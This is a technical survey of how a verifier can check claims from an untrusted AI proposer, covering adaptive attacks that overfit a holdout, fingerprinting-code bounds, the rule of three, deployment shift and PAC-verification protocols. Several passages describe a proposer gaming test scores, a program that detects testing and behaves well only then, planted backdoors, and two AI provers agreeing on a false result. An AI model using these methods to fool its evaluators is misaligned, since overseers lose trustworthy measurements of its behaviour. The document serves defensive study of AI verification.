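The proposer uses only one bit from each score: whether it was above or below 50%. Counting transcripts gave a margin of 19 points after 1,000 one-bit answers, and this attack produces an error of 10 points with the same number, so a cleverer proof could at best halve the margin. Capping the number of favorable answers works much better. Around half of all random lists score above 50%, so a verifier that stops at the seventh one will stop after about 14 submissions, when the vote has gained only about one point. The Ladder also cuts off most of the feedback, although *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) describes a modified attack that uses a set of easy cases to offset each submission.

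Keeping the test inputs secret doesn't stop the attack either. *Climbing a shaky ladder* points out that random functions can replace random lists. The proposer could submit a program that hashes each input and answers yes or no according to the hash's first bit. It could submit a thousand such programs, each with a different hash function, and the final program would take their majority vote.

Random two-class labels are the easiest to attack. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) analyzes a similar attack in which the analyst guesses each label separately, and proves a gain that falls as 1/m, where m is the number of classes. In a more elaborate attack, from *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries* (2019), the analyst reasons about many labels together, and the gain falls only as 1/√m, up to logarithmic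 factors.

Proposers usually start with something much better than random guesses, and the method still works. Take two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 90% accurate, both on the holdout and in general, and that disagree on 1,000 of the 10,000 cases. Each must be right on half of those. The proposer submits 1,000 random mixtures that follow one classifier or the other on the disputed cases, reverses the choices in every mixture that scores below 90%, and takes a majority vote. Accuracy on the holdout rises to about 92.9%, while true accuracy stays at 90%. A verifier testing a claim of 91% with the usual margin of 1.4 points would accept it.

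### How answers reveal the sample

A verifier can defend against this attack by adding noise to its answers, which makes about n² adaptive queries safe, compared with roughly n for exact scores. In *Preventing False Discovery in Interactive Data Analysis is Hard*, Hardt and Ullman (2014) proved that there is a limit to how many adaptive queries any procedure can safely answer. They call such a procedure an oracle; it is called a mechanism in later papers.

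They first consider natural mechanisms, whose answers depend only on the values a query takes on the sample cases. A verifier that grades a program only by running it on the holdout is natural, whether or not it adds noise, but one that also runs the program on other inputs or reads its code is not.

The attack uses a fingerprinting code, a tool developed against film piracy. A distributor puts a different pattern of hidden marks in each customer's copy of a film. Several customers may splice their copies together to blur the marks, but if the patterns come from a suitable fingerprinting code, the distributor can still trace the spliced film to at least one of them. In the attack on a holdout, the customers are the 2,000n cases in a known population, and the pirates are the n cases that the verifier happens to hold. Each query assigns a random value to every case in the population. The answer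 is like one frame of the pirated film, since the mechanism can build it only from the values on its own cases.

An accurate answer must therefore correlate slightly with the values on the holdout cases, but not with the values on other cases. One case among n influences each answer by about 1/n, so after k queries its influence adds up to about k/n. If the answers contain noise of a fixed size, the total for a case outside the holdout fluctuates by about √k, so the signal exceeds the noise once k exceeds n². Without added noise the fluctuations are smaller, and the holdout cases start to become identifiable after about n queries.

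Once the proposer has identified nearly the whole holdout, it submits a query that is 0 on those cases and 1 on the rest of the population. The true average is nearly 1, because the holdout contains at most one case in 2,000. A natural mechanism receives almost all zeros, so it can't distinguish this query from one that is 0 everywhere, and it must get at least one of them badly wrong.

### The limit of about n² queries

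A mechanism that isn't natural could escape by evaluating the query outside its sample. Hardt and Ullman prevent this with encryption. Every case in their population includes its own secret key, and the query contains the value for each case in encrypted form. The mechanism can decrypt only the values for cases in its sample, so if it runs in a reasonable time, it has to behave like a natural one. The proof assumes that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. Cryptographers call these one-way functions and regard their existence as the minimal assumption for secure encryption.

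Hardt and Ullman recover the cases one at a time, using about n² queries for each and removing every identified case from later queries, so their limit is about n³. *Interactive Fingerprinting Codes and the Hardness of Preventing False Discovery* (Steinke and Ullman, 2015) reduced that limit to order n² with a code designed for a television series rather than a film. The distributor checks each pirated episode as it appears and cancels a pirate's subscription as soon as the code identifies them, so a single run of the code finds all the pirates.

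Steinke and Ullman prove that no efficient mechanism can be relied on to stay within 0.99 of the truth for even 60% of an adaptive sequence of order n² queries. The true answers lie between −1 and 1, so a mechanism that always answers 0 is never off by more than 1, and no efficient mechanism can guarantee much better. Below the limit of order n² queries, a verifier can give accurate answers with differential privacy, but above it, accurate answers expose most of the sample. Steinke and Ullman conclude that an efficient verifier answering arbitrary queries might as well use a private method, because no other efficient method can answer many more.

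The theorem applies only when each case has enough attributes. With ten yes-or-no attributes, only 1,024 cases are possible, and a sample of 10,000 would describe the entire distribution well. When the number of attributes is of order n² or more, where n is the sample size, the limit holds without cryptographic assumptions, even for a mechanism with unlimited computing power. Hardt and Ullman give the example of genome studies, where the cases are hundreds of patients and the attributes are millions of positions in the genome.

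Recent work has made the limit more exact. To answer k adaptive queries to within α, a method by Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams*, needs a sample of about

$$\frac{\sqrt{k}}{\alpha}+\frac{1}{\alpha^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. The second term is the cost of a single query, and the first is the cost of adaptivity. For a million queries accurate to one point, the formula gives 110,000 cases, compared with ten million for the earlier methods based on noise and ten billion for a fresh sample per query. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which can be large. The formula nearly matches the lower bound that follows from the attacks, and *Fingerprinting Codes Meet Geometry* (2024) extends that bound to mechanisms that are accurate about the distribution but not necessarily about their own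 sample. Gribelyuk and colleagues report that they verified their results in Lean, so a proof checker now vouches for a theorem about what statistical tests can do.

Randomness is essential to these methods if the proposer has unlimited computing power. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?*, show that such a proposer can defeat any deterministic mechanism after about n log n queries. In the simplest version of the attack, the proposer lists every dataset the verifier might hold, simulates the mechanism on each, and looks for a query that will eliminate a constant fraction of the list whatever the answer. Adding b secret random bits delays the failure by only about b queries. However, Cohen and colleagues prove that against a proposer with realistic computing power, the verifier can still answer about n² queries by extracting a short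 random seed from its own sample and expanding it with a pseudorandom generator.

### A proposer with no advantage

In the proofs of Hardt and Ullman and of Steinke and Ullman, the proposer chooses the distribution and knows all the secret keys in it. This assumption seems too strong, because someone who already knew the whole population would have little reason to ask a verifier about it. Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, therefore divide the adversary into two programs that can't communicate. The sampler chooses the distribution and gives the mechanism its cases, and the analyst asks the queries.

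They prove that the limit stays at order n² for efficient mechanisms, under a stronger assumption. The new attack needs public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a secret key can read it. Every case in the population contains its own secret key and a public key that is the same for all cases. The analyst uses its first queries to read the public key one bit at a time. Each bit is the same in every case, so its average value is the bit itself. The analyst can then encrypt a value for each case in the population without knowing any of the secret keys, and the rest of the attack proceeds as before.

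Nissim and colleagues also show that any attack of the known kind would need this stronger assumption. Suppose two people play the sampler and the analyst over a public channel, and the sampler answers each query with its average on the sample. Both can work out the true answer to the last query, the sampler by drawing more cases from the distribution and the analyst from how they built the query. If an eavesdropper could also work it out from the exchange, a mechanism could do the same and survive the attack. So if the attack succeeds, the two have agreed on a secret over a public channel, which is what public-key cryptography makes possible. No such protocol is secure against an eavesdropper with unlimited computing power, so an attack of this kind can't defeat every mechanism if mechanisms may also compute without limit. Whether some other balanced attack could is an open question.

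An AI that knows more than its verifier may resemble either model. The original model fits exactly if the AI chose the distribution, either by writing the simulator that produces the test cases or by supplying the dataset from which the verifier drew the holdout. If the verifier collected the cases itself and the AI merely understands the subject better, the AI has no hidden keys to exploit, although it may already know the true average of many queries that the verifier can only estimate. The difference is small for a verifier that grades programs by running them on the holdout. The fingerprinting attack on a natural mechanism needs only a list of the cases that might be in the holdout, with no secrets, and an AI trained on most of the public data in a field could have such a list. The original model is therefore safer to assume. Assuming an ignorant proposer would not raise the worst-case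 limit for efficient mechanisms, as long as public-key cryptography is secure.

The limit's practical importance is less clear. Patient records don't contain encryption keys, and n² is 100 million queries for a holdout of 10,000 cases. Nissim and colleagues see such bounds as a reason to look for methods that work when the distribution comes from some well-behaved family, since the bounds rule out a general solution. The random-label attack is a more immediate concern for a verifier that publishes exact scores, because it works on ordinary data and does serious damage after a thousand queries.

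### Fresh data and fewer answers

The impossibility theorems apply to mechanisms that must answer every query. A verifier can avoid them by refusing to answer once a budget runs out or, like the Ladder, by publishing a new score only for a clear improvement.

Using fresh data for every claim also avoids the problem, but if the claims come in batches, the verifier can save most of that data by using one fresh set per batch. The random-label attack has only two batches, the 1,000 random lists and then the vote. If the verifier scores the lists on one half of its 10,000 cases and the vote on the other half, the vote gets about 50%, with a margin of 1.9 points. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* points out that someone who knows the number of batches can also bound the error in advance and judge whether the analysis is worth running.

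Kaggle competitions already use a simple version of this, ranking entries on one part of the test set during the contest and picking the winners on another. In Blum and Hardt's simulation, the combined random guesses did no better than chance on the 8,000 labels the leaderboard had not used.

### No failures in 10,000 trials

Even a verifier that takes all these precautions can miss rare failures. Suppose it runs a program on 10,000 fresh cases and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5% when p is 0.03%. The verifier can therefore rule out failure rates above about 0.03% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. At a rate of 0.03%, ten million uses would produce about 3,000 failures.

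If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. This is known as the rule of three. For 10,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.03%, and a single failure would raise it to about 0.047%. The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate, and the true rate may well be zero. The verifier would need 30 million trials without a failure to lower the limit to one failure in ten million uses.

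The limit is worse for small groups. If 2% of the cases come from patients with one condition, about 200 of the 10,000 trials concern them, and a perfect result is consistent with a failure rate of 1.5% in that group. A group that makes up 0.1% of cases would have about ten trials. The program could fail on a quarter of such cases and still have a better than 5% chance of passing all ten trials.

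### When deployment differs from the test

The rule of three assumes that the cases in deployment come from the test distribution. Suppose the program always fails on one unusual kind of input and never on any other, and that this kind makes up 0.01% of the test distribution. A test of 10,000 cases will include one such input on average and has a 37% chance of including none. If these inputs make up 1% of the cases in deployment, the program will fail 100 times as often as it would on the test distribution. The verifier could not have learned this from the test, even though 99% of the cases may be the same in deployment as in the test.

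A verifier can extend its guarantee if it knows how large the shift can be. If no kind of case is more than c times as common in deployment as in the test, the failure rate in deployment is at most c times the rate on the test distribution. With c = 10, the limit of 0.03% becomes 0.3%. The verifier has to get c from knowledge of how people will use the program, because the holdout provides no information about it. No finite c exists if deployment includes a kind of case that never occurs in the test distribution.

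An untrusted proposer could cause the shift deliberately, by supplying a program that detects when it is being tested and behaves well only then. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no efficient tester can find by running the model on inputs it chooses. More cases from the test distribution would reduce the statistical margin of error but would not expose either problem.

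### When the same record fits a safe and a harmful system

Behera and Payal (2026), in *Post-Audit Mirage*, state the general limit as a theorem about audits. They consider an AI agent whose proposed new rule for who may access a system passes every offline check. The rule stays safe after deployment in one possible world, but in another, different people begin to use a sensitive route and the rule harms a small group. If the record available before deployment has the same distribution in both worlds, any procedure that relies only on that record will approve the rule equally often in both.

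Let p be the probability that the procedure approves the rule, q the probability that it rejects it, and r the probability that it declines to decide. The procedure errs with probability p in the harmful world, where approval is wrong, and with probability q in the safe world, where rejection is wrong. Since p + q = 1 − r, the larger of the two is at least (1 − r)/2. A procedure that declines to decide 20% of the time must be wrong at least 40% of the time in one of the worlds. The proof does not depend on the size of the record, so an infinitely large holdout would have the same limit. Behera and Payal describe the argument as standard and add a benchmark that puts it into practice.

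The benchmark contains 272 pairs of simulated deployments in which an agent changes access rules, schedules or the use of a shared server. One deployment in each pair is safe and the other is harmful. Over 50 rounds of updates per pair, all 13,600 public inputs were byte-for-byte identical between the two deployments, and each of nine decision procedures made the same choices for both. Behera and Payal built the pairs to look the same, so this result was guaranteed. The experiment confirms that no information about the outcomes leaked into the public record. Behera and Payal make no claim about how often real audits face such pairs, and the experiment provides no evidence on that question.

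### Testing on deployment cases

Observing outcomes in deployment can overcome this limit. Behera and Payal's monitor collects new outcomes after the update, labeled by group and marked as harmful or not. It approves the update only if the upper confidence limit on the rate of harm is at or below a threshold for every required group, and rejects it if the lower limit for any group is above the threshold. Otherwise it reports the result as undecided. After 20,000 attempted observations per deployment, the monitor gave the right answer in at least 16 of 20 simulated runs for each of the 272 safe and 272 harmful deployments. It approved none of the harmful ones in the final summary. Behera and Payal caution that observing no errors does not mean there is no risk. Even if the 272 harmful deployments had been a random sample from a larger population, the rule of three would allow an error rate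 of up to 1.1%.

In a further experiment, Behera and Payal set the threshold at a 15% rate of harm and varied how far the true rate was from the threshold, how common the affected group was, and what share of the outcomes the monitor could see. Only four of the 18 combinations gave reliable decisions within 20,000 attempted observations. The reason is that the monitor's formula gives small samples a wide margin. If a group accounts for 2% of the cases, 20,000 observations include about 400 of its members. With two groups and a total error allowance of 5%, the margin for those 400 is about 14 points, which is more than the largest difference tested between the true rate and the threshold, 10 points. The margin is this wide partly because the monitor can check the results after every observation.

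The monitor also requires that outcomes are independent, that the rate of harm in each group stays the same, and that missing outcomes have nothing to do with harm. If injured people are less likely to report what happened, the monitor will approve updates that it should reject, and it can't detect this from the reports it receives.

A verifier can meet some of these conditions by choosing at random which uses to check, after the program has responded. The checked cases then come from the deployment distribution, and the program can't behave differently on them because they haven't been chosen yet when it responds. If the verifier checks 10,000 of ten million uses and finds no failures, it can conclude with 95% confidence that at most about 3,000 of the ten million were failures. But any failures have already happened by then. The conclusion also covers only the period sampled, so a program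 that began to misbehave on a certain date would pass every check of its earlier uses.

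## Theorems on checking a claim with help from an untrusted prover

A verifier can learn how often a program fails by checking randomly chosen uses of it, but these checks do not show whether a better program exists. An AI that submits a model may claim that no other model of the same kind does noticeably better. Over the past decade, computer scientists have studied how the party making such a claim could help a verifier check it, even if the verifier does not trust that party. They call this party the prover because it supplies evidence along with its claim.

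### Why it is hard to check that nothing does better

The verifier can test one fixed model without help. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* that this is enough if the verifier already knows that some model in the class makes almost no errors, since it then only has to check that the submitted model does too. Otherwise, it has to estimate the lowest error rate in the class, which depends on models that nobody has submitted.

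The difficulty grows with the VC dimension of the class, which is the largest number d such that the models in the class can label some set of d cases in every possible way. For example, suppose each model labels a patient ill if a blood level is at or above some cutoff. A single patient can get either label, depending on the cutoff. With two patients, no cutoff labels the one with the lower level ill and the other healthy, so this class has VC dimension 1. Finding a model whose error is within ε of the best requires on the order of d/ε² labeled cases. For d = 1 million and ε = 5 percentage points, that is 400 million cases, ignoring constants.

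Without a prover, checking can take nearly as many cases as learning. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a class of VC dimension d for which it takes on the order of d/log d cases just to tell whether the lowest error rate is below one fixed level or above a higher one.

### PAC verification

Let L(h) be the true error rate of a model h, and L(H) the lowest error rate in a class H. In PAC verification (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), the verifier and the prover exchange messages, and the verifier then either outputs a model or rejects. Goldwasser and colleagues require two conditions for every distribution in a stated family, every margin ε and every failure probability δ:

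- **Completeness:** if the prover is honest, then with probability at least 1 − δ the verifier outputs a model h with L(h) ≤ α·L(H) + ε.
- **Soundness:** whatever the prover does, the verifier outputs a model with L(h) > α·L(H) + ε with probability at most δ.

The strict version has α = 1. With α = 2, a verifier may accept a model with a 20% error rate when the best model's error rate is 10%.

In the basic version, the prover and the verifier each draw labeled cases independently from the test distribution, and each has private random numbers. In other versions, the prover can get the label of any case it chooses, while the verifier gets only randomly drawn labeled cases. The verifier and the honest prover can use only a practical amount of data and computing time. A dishonest prover has no such limits and may know the whole distribution.

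Cryptographic methods can prove that a company ran a given program on given data. As Goldwasser and colleagues note, these methods would not reveal skewed training data or a training run that ended in a poor model. PAC verification tests the resulting model, so the verifier does not need to know how the prover found it.

### A certificate of unavoidable errors

Suppose a hospital has d equally large groups of patients and wants a separate blood-test cutoff for each. A model is a list of d cutoffs, which Goldwasser and colleagues call a multi-threshold. The class of these models has VC dimension d, because one patient from each group can receive any combination of labels.

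With a single group, the prover can show that every cutoff makes errors. It names two levels, a and b, with a no higher than b, and claims that 10% of the patients are ill with a level below a, and another 10% are healthy with a level of b or more. Any cutoff at or above a misses all the ill patients below a. Any cutoff below a is also below b, so it calls all the healthy patients at or above b ill. Every cutoff therefore has an error rate of at least 10%, and the verifier can confirm this by estimating the two percentages. Goldwasser and colleagues call such evidence a certificate of loss. They prove that there is always a certificate showing at least half of the lowest possible error rate, but even the best certificate may show no more than half. If a and b are equal in this example, a cutoff at that level makes both kinds of error, 20% in total, and may still be the best available.

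With d groups, the certificate gives two levels for each group, which define 2d regions plus one for all remaining patients. Estimating every region's share of patients from scratch would take on the order of d cases. But the prover has already listed the shares, so the verifier only has to test whether its own sample fits them. If the prover lists equal shares for N regions and the list is correct, two random patients fall in the same region with probability 1/N. If the true shares are unequal, such matches are more frequent. Matches begin to appear after about √N patients, for the same reason that two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday. Similar tests work when the listed shares are unequal.

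The whole protocol needs only one message:

1. The prover uses its own data to find a model h and to build a certificate that every model has an error rate of at least ℓ.
2. It sends h, ℓ and the certificate to the verifier.
3. The verifier estimates the error rate of h to within ε/6 on its own cases, and rejects if the estimate is above 2ℓ + ε/3.
4. It sorts its cases into the regions and rejects if the counts do not fit the certificate.
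5. If neither test fails, it accepts h.

A dishonest prover that overstates ℓ is likely to fail step 4, and one that understates it makes step 3 harder to pass. Except with the allowed probability of error, passing step 4 means L(H) is at least ℓ − ε/4, and passing step 3 means L(h) is at most 2ℓ + ε/2. So L(h) ≤ 2L(H) + ε, which is soundness with α = 2.

The verifier needs on the order of √d log d/ε⁶ cases. The square root greatly reduces the number of cases when d is large. The factor of 2 in the error rate does not explain this reduction, because without a prover, even finding a model with at most about twice the lowest error rate takes on the order of d/log d cases. However, the sixth power of ε makes the number of cases grow quickly as ε shrinks. At ε = 5 points, this protocol needs fewer cases than learning only if d is above roughly 26 billion, even ignoring the logarithm. Goldwasser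 and colleagues believe that ε² could replace ε⁶.

Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, found a protocol that comes close to this and also achieves α = 1. It works for multi-thresholds and for unions of d intervals, which are models that label a case positive if it falls inside any of d ranges. The verifier needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 cases. For d = 1 million and ε = 5 points, that is about 1.8 million cases, compared with 400 million for learning.

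The honest prover needs many more cases. In Mutreja and Shafer's theorem, the number is on the order of d²/ε⁴, up to a logarithmic factor, which is about 10^17 in this example. A better analysis might lower this number, but for now the completeness guarantee applies only to a prover with more data than anyone has. Soundness doesn't depend on how much data the prover has, so a prover with less can still try to convince the verifier, and the verifier risks only rejecting a good model.

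### How much a prover can save

Mutreja and Shafer also prove that no protocol can do much better. For every class of VC dimension d, a verifier with α = 1 needs at least on the order of √d/ε² labeled cases.

The proof uses d cases that the class can label in every possible way, each equally likely to be drawn. In one possible world, a fair coin decides the label every time a case is drawn, so every model is wrong half the time. In another, each case has a preferred label that appears with probability 1/2 + ε, so a model that gave every case its preferred label would have an error rate of 1/2 − ε. The preferred labels are chosen at random, so a verifier that sees each case only once gets what looks like a series of fair coin tosses in both worlds. To tell the worlds apart, it needs cases that come up more than once, and these are rare until it has drawn about √d. The prover can't make up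 for this, because an honest prover must be able to get some model accepted in the first world, and a dishonest prover can send the same messages in the second.

A verifier can always learn a model itself from on the order of d cases, so verification takes between √d and d cases, depending on the class. Goldwasser and colleagues constructed a class that requires close to d. There are 2d² possible cases, and the correct label is always positive. Every model in the class labels exactly half of the cases positive and half negative, so the best model is the one whose negative half comes up least often. The verifier doesn't know how often each case comes up.

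If all the cases are equally common, every model has an error rate of 50%, and an honest prover must be able to get one accepted. Suppose instead that only the positive half of one model ever comes up, so that this model makes no errors. With far fewer than d draws, the verifier will probably see no case twice and can't distinguish the two situations. A dishonest prover can then send the same messages the honest prover would send in the first situation. The verifier would accept the same model whichever half comes up, but no model is nearly perfect for two different halves, because the halves in this class overlap too little. The verifier therefore needs on the order of d cases, whatever data the prover has. Learning takes at most about log d times as many.

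This result applies only if the verifier must output a model from the class. Otherwise, the prover could submit the rule "always positive", and the verifier could confirm it with a simple test. A verifier that will accept a good model of any form may therefore have an easier task than one that needs the best model of a given type.

Mutreja and Shafer also propose a weaker claim for the prover to establish. Many popular learning algorithms are not proven to come close to the best model in a class, so the verifier can instead ask for a model whose error is at most ε above the average error of a particular algorithm's output. They give a protocol for algorithms that use only estimated averages. It saves data if the algorithm's queries divide the possible cases into few enough groups. This might suit a customer who wants the result of a standard training method without paying for the data.

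### Questions with known answers

A verifier may have many cases but few labels, like a hospital with thousands of scans but only a few hundred confirmed diagnoses. Goldwasser and colleagues let the verifier ask the prover for the missing labels and mix in cases whose labels the verifier already knows. The prover can't tell which these are, so the verifier will probably catch it if it lies often.

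According to *Refereed Learning* (Canetti, Linder and Wagaman, 2026), estimating a model's error to within η in this way takes about 1/η² unlabeled cases and 1/η labeled ones. For η = 1 percentage point, that is 10,000 scans and 100 diagnoses, ignoring constants. The constants matter because, by the rule of three, 100 correct answers rule out only a rate of false labels above 3%, and the verifier would need 300 to rule out a rate above 1%. Even 300 diagnoses is far fewer than the 10,000 it would need to label every scan itself.

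Hidden questions can also help with problems that the verifier could not solve alone. Any function of n yes-or-no inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity depends only on whether an even or odd number of certain inputs are "yes". If a verifier knows which parities have large weights, it can estimate those weights from random cases. But there are 2^n parities, and cryptographers widely assume that no efficient algorithm can find those with large weights from random cases when the labels contain errors. An algorithm that can choose its own inputs can find them efficiently.

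Goldwasser and colleagues have the verifier run that algorithm and ask the prover for every value it needs. The verifier includes random cases it has already seen among its questions. To hide an important parity, the prover would have to give many wrong answers, and some would probably concern those cases. Extra parities on the final list do no harm, since the verifier will find that their weights are small.

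*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves on this protocol and extends it to other classes. To find the t largest weights, its verifier needs a number of random cases that depends on t and the margin of error, but not on the number of inputs. For functions that depend on only k of the inputs, the verifier needs on the order of 2^k cases. If ten of 20,000 genes determined a trait, it would need about 1,000 cases, ignoring constants, and it would need the same number if there were a million genes.

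They also give a protocol for circuits with a fixed number of layers of simple logic gates, including gates that compute parities. Nobody knows how to learn this class efficiently from random cases alone, even when such a circuit produced all the labels. With a prover's help, the verifier can learn it using a number of cases that grows somewhat faster than any power of n, but the error may exceed the lowest possible by a factor that grows with a power of log n.

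All three results assume that every combination of inputs is equally likely and that the prover can obtain the label for any combination. Patients' genes do not meet the first condition. A laboratory experiment could meet both if the verifier set the inputs at random and the prover could run its own experiments.

Gur and colleagues also show that if the honest prover may have unlimited computing power, the verifier needs only a constant number of labeled cases for any class and any distribution of inputs. They call the model trivial in this form. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a simple way to use so few cases when the inputs fully determine the label. The prover sends the true labeling rule, and the verifier tests it like any other fixed claim. The prover must be able to find the rule, and the rule must be short enough to send and fast enough to run. Needing so few cases here does not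 contradict Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound, because the labels in their hard examples are partly random.

### Claims about a distribution

An AI may also make a claim about a population without proposing a model. It might report how many different DNA sequences a soil sample contains (the support size), or how unpredictable the next sequence is (the entropy). If there are N possible sequences, estimating either quantity without help takes nearly N draws, because a smaller sample gives little information about the many rare sequences it has missed.

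With a prover's help, the verifier needs only about √N draws, ignoring constants and logarithms. For N = 1 million, that is about 1,000 draws instead of nearly a million. The result covers every property that renaming the sequences would not change. *Differentially Private Verification of Distribution Properties* (Du, Dwork and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a 2022 paper by Herman and Rothblum.

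The birthday effect again explains why on the order of √N draws can be enough. A prover that knew the whole distribution could send a table of all N probabilities. The verifier would use that many draws to test whether its sample fits the table, and then compute the entropy from the table. Researchers in this field also try to keep messages short, and a table with a million entries is long.

In Herman and Rothblum's protocol, the verifier's message to the prover may depend on its sample and on secret random choices. The message can therefore reveal something about the sample, which matters if the verifier wants to keep the data confidential or reuse it. In a public-coin protocol, the verifier sends only random bits that are independent of its sample. Herman later gave a public-coin protocol for the same properties. It uses about N^(2/3) draws, or 10,000 for N = 1 million.

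Du and colleagues ask whether the verifier can send informative messages and still protect its sample through differential privacy. For protocols with one message in each direction, they prove that strict privacy removes the advantage of secret choices. If a sample has s cases and the privacy parameter is at most on the order of 1/√s (0.01 for 10,000 cases), any such protocol has a public-coin equivalent that needs about the same number of cases and the same amount of communication. Secret choices do reduce both requirements when the privacy limit is very loose.

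### Patterns are easier to verify than their absence

Canonne, Polgar and colleagues (2026), in *Verification of Statistical Properties*, show that the number of draws a verifier needs can depend on which answer the prover claims is correct. Chiesa and Gur proved in 2018 that if the prover claims a distribution over N values is uniform, the verifier still needs on the order of √N draws. That is as many as it would need alone, because the prover gives it no information. An honest prover would answer as if the distribution were uniform, and the verifier could work out those answers itself.

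If the prover claims instead that the distribution is far from uniform, Canonne and colleagues prove that a constant number of draws is enough to check the claim, however large N is. Without a prover, distinguishing a distribution close to uniform from one far from it takes on the order of N/log N draws.

A guessing game shows how this can work. In each round, the verifier secretly tosses a coin. On heads it sends the prover a fresh draw from the distribution, and on tails it sends a value chosen uniformly at random from all N possible values. The prover guesses which it received. If the distribution is uniform, no prover can be right more than half the time on average. If the distribution is instead uniform over only half of the values, a prover that knows which half can be right 75% of the time. Over 100 rounds, a verifier that requires at least 63 correct guesses would make the wrong decision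 less than 1% of the time in either situation. It would need about 50 draws from the distribution, whether N is a thousand or a trillion.

Canonne and colleagues extend the result to claims that a distribution is far from every member of a family, if the family is simple enough to learn from few draws. A verifier can also confirm that two datasets differ substantially with a constant number of draws, using two provers that each know one of the datasets. In the protocol for non-uniformity, the verifier learns almost nothing else about the prover's data, which would matter to a company that wants to sell it.

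In PAC verification, too, testing a claim that no model does better than a certain accuracy takes much more data than testing a claim that a given model reaches it. An AI can demonstrate a pattern by making predictions that would be unlikely to succeed if the pattern didn't exist. It can't demonstrate the absence of any pattern this way, so the verifier has to search for one itself.

A verifier needs less data if it only has to detect certain kinds of pattern. Suppose each patient has 100 yes-or-no attributes. Testing whether all 2^100 combinations are equally common takes on the order of 2^50 patients, or about 10^15. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) considers a verifier that only needs to detect differences visible to some rule in a fixed class, such as decision trees of limited size. If the class has VC dimension d, on the order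 of d/ε² patients are enough. The verifier compares how often each rule holds in its sample with how often it should hold, and rejects if any rule is too far off.

They also prove a more exact bound using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the rules in a class can fit random labels on a sample of m cases. About m cases are enough for the test once m is large enough that the rules fit random labels poorly. If the rules still fit them well at m cases, any test needs at least on the order of √m cases.

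Bun and colleagues connect these tests to PAC verification in both directions. A test for the right class of rules gives a protocol in which the verifier needs few cases, and they use this to get new protocols for unions of intervals and of multidimensional rectangles. Conversely, a protocol gives a test of this kind if it is designed for one distribution of inputs and the verifier is allowed to reject when the inputs come from another. The lower bound for these tests therefore applies to such protocols too. The choice of rules matters for security when the AI is untrusted, because a dataset can pass even if it differs greatly from the stated distribution in ways that only a more complicated rule would detect.

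### Two competing provers

In refereed learning, the verifier consults two provers and assumes that at least one is honest, without knowing which. Canetti and colleagues use this setup to compare two models whose inner workings the verifier can't examine. Their example is a pair of programs that predict how proteins interact. Checking a single prediction can require scientists to make and purify the proteins, then examine them under an electron microscope.

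To compare the two models' error rates to within 1 point, a verifier working alone would need about 10,000 such experiments, ignoring constants. With two provers, it needs at most one experiment. It sends the same 10,000 cases to both provers, and each reports the two models' predictions and the true result for every case. If the reports agree completely, they are correct, because one of the provers is honest. If they differ, the verifier checks one disagreement to find out which prover lied, then uses the other prover's report for all the cases.

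Comparing the models is harder when both are very good. If one is wrong once in a million cases and the other twice, a random sample of 10,000 will probably contain no errors by either. Canetti and colleagues therefore sample only from cases where the models disagree. When the models agree, both are right or both are wrong, so these cases don't affect which is better. But disagreements may be too rare for the verifier to find, and dishonest provers could offer a biased selection. Their procedure lets the verifier draw random cases of disagreement with the provers' help and be sure that the selection is fair.

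When answers are either right or wrong and all inputs are equally likely, the verifier chooses a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times the lower of the two models' error rates. It still checks the true answer only once, and the communication grows with 1/ε² and a power of the input length. For more general losses and input distributions, the factor is 3 + ε.

In general, the provers may need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the length of the input. Canetti and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions about computational hardness, this is unavoidable even if everyone can read the models' code. They also prove that a verifier whose only access to the truth is random labeled cases needs at least about 1/η of them to compare very accurate models with a margin of η.

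The assumption that one prover is honest is a serious limitation when both are AI systems. Two copies of the same AI might agree on a false result, and two different systems trained on similar data might share an error, leaving the verifier no disagreement to check. Canetti and colleagues suggest that the guarantees often seem to hold if both provers are self-interested but want opposite outcomes, though their definition requires an honest prover. Measurement error can also make honest repetitions of an experiment give different results. A disagreement then no longer proves that someone lied, and a single check may identify the wrong prover.

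### What the verifier must still provide

With a single prover, these protocols are sound in a similar way to a proof checker. The verifier need not trust the prover's data, methods or motives, and a more capable prover is no more likely to get a false claim accepted. The verifier can also make that probability very small. In PAC verification the required sample grows only with log(1/δ), and Canonne and colleagues prove that repeating a protocol on a distribution reduces the error exponentially.

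A proof checker works for every theorem someone can state and prove in its language, but each of these protocols covers one kind of claim. The known ones concern thresholds, intervals, rectangles, parities and small circuits, which are much simpler than the neural networks an AI would usually submit. Mutreja and Shafer write that "very little is currently known" about PAC verification. Also, anyone who runs the kernel can verify a formal proof, but relying on a certificate of loss requires having a sample from the distribution or trusting someone who has one.

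The assumption that the verifier has that sample is the one most likely to fail. Canonne and colleagues call it deeply unrealistic in many scenarios for a customer to have √N cases from a dataset it has not yet bought. If the seller provides the cases, it could choose them to fit its claim. A constant number of cases would be easier to obtain. For instance, the seller could commit to the full dataset before the customer picks a few records at random. For a claim about the world, the verifier can collect its own cases, but the number it needs grows with √d or √N.

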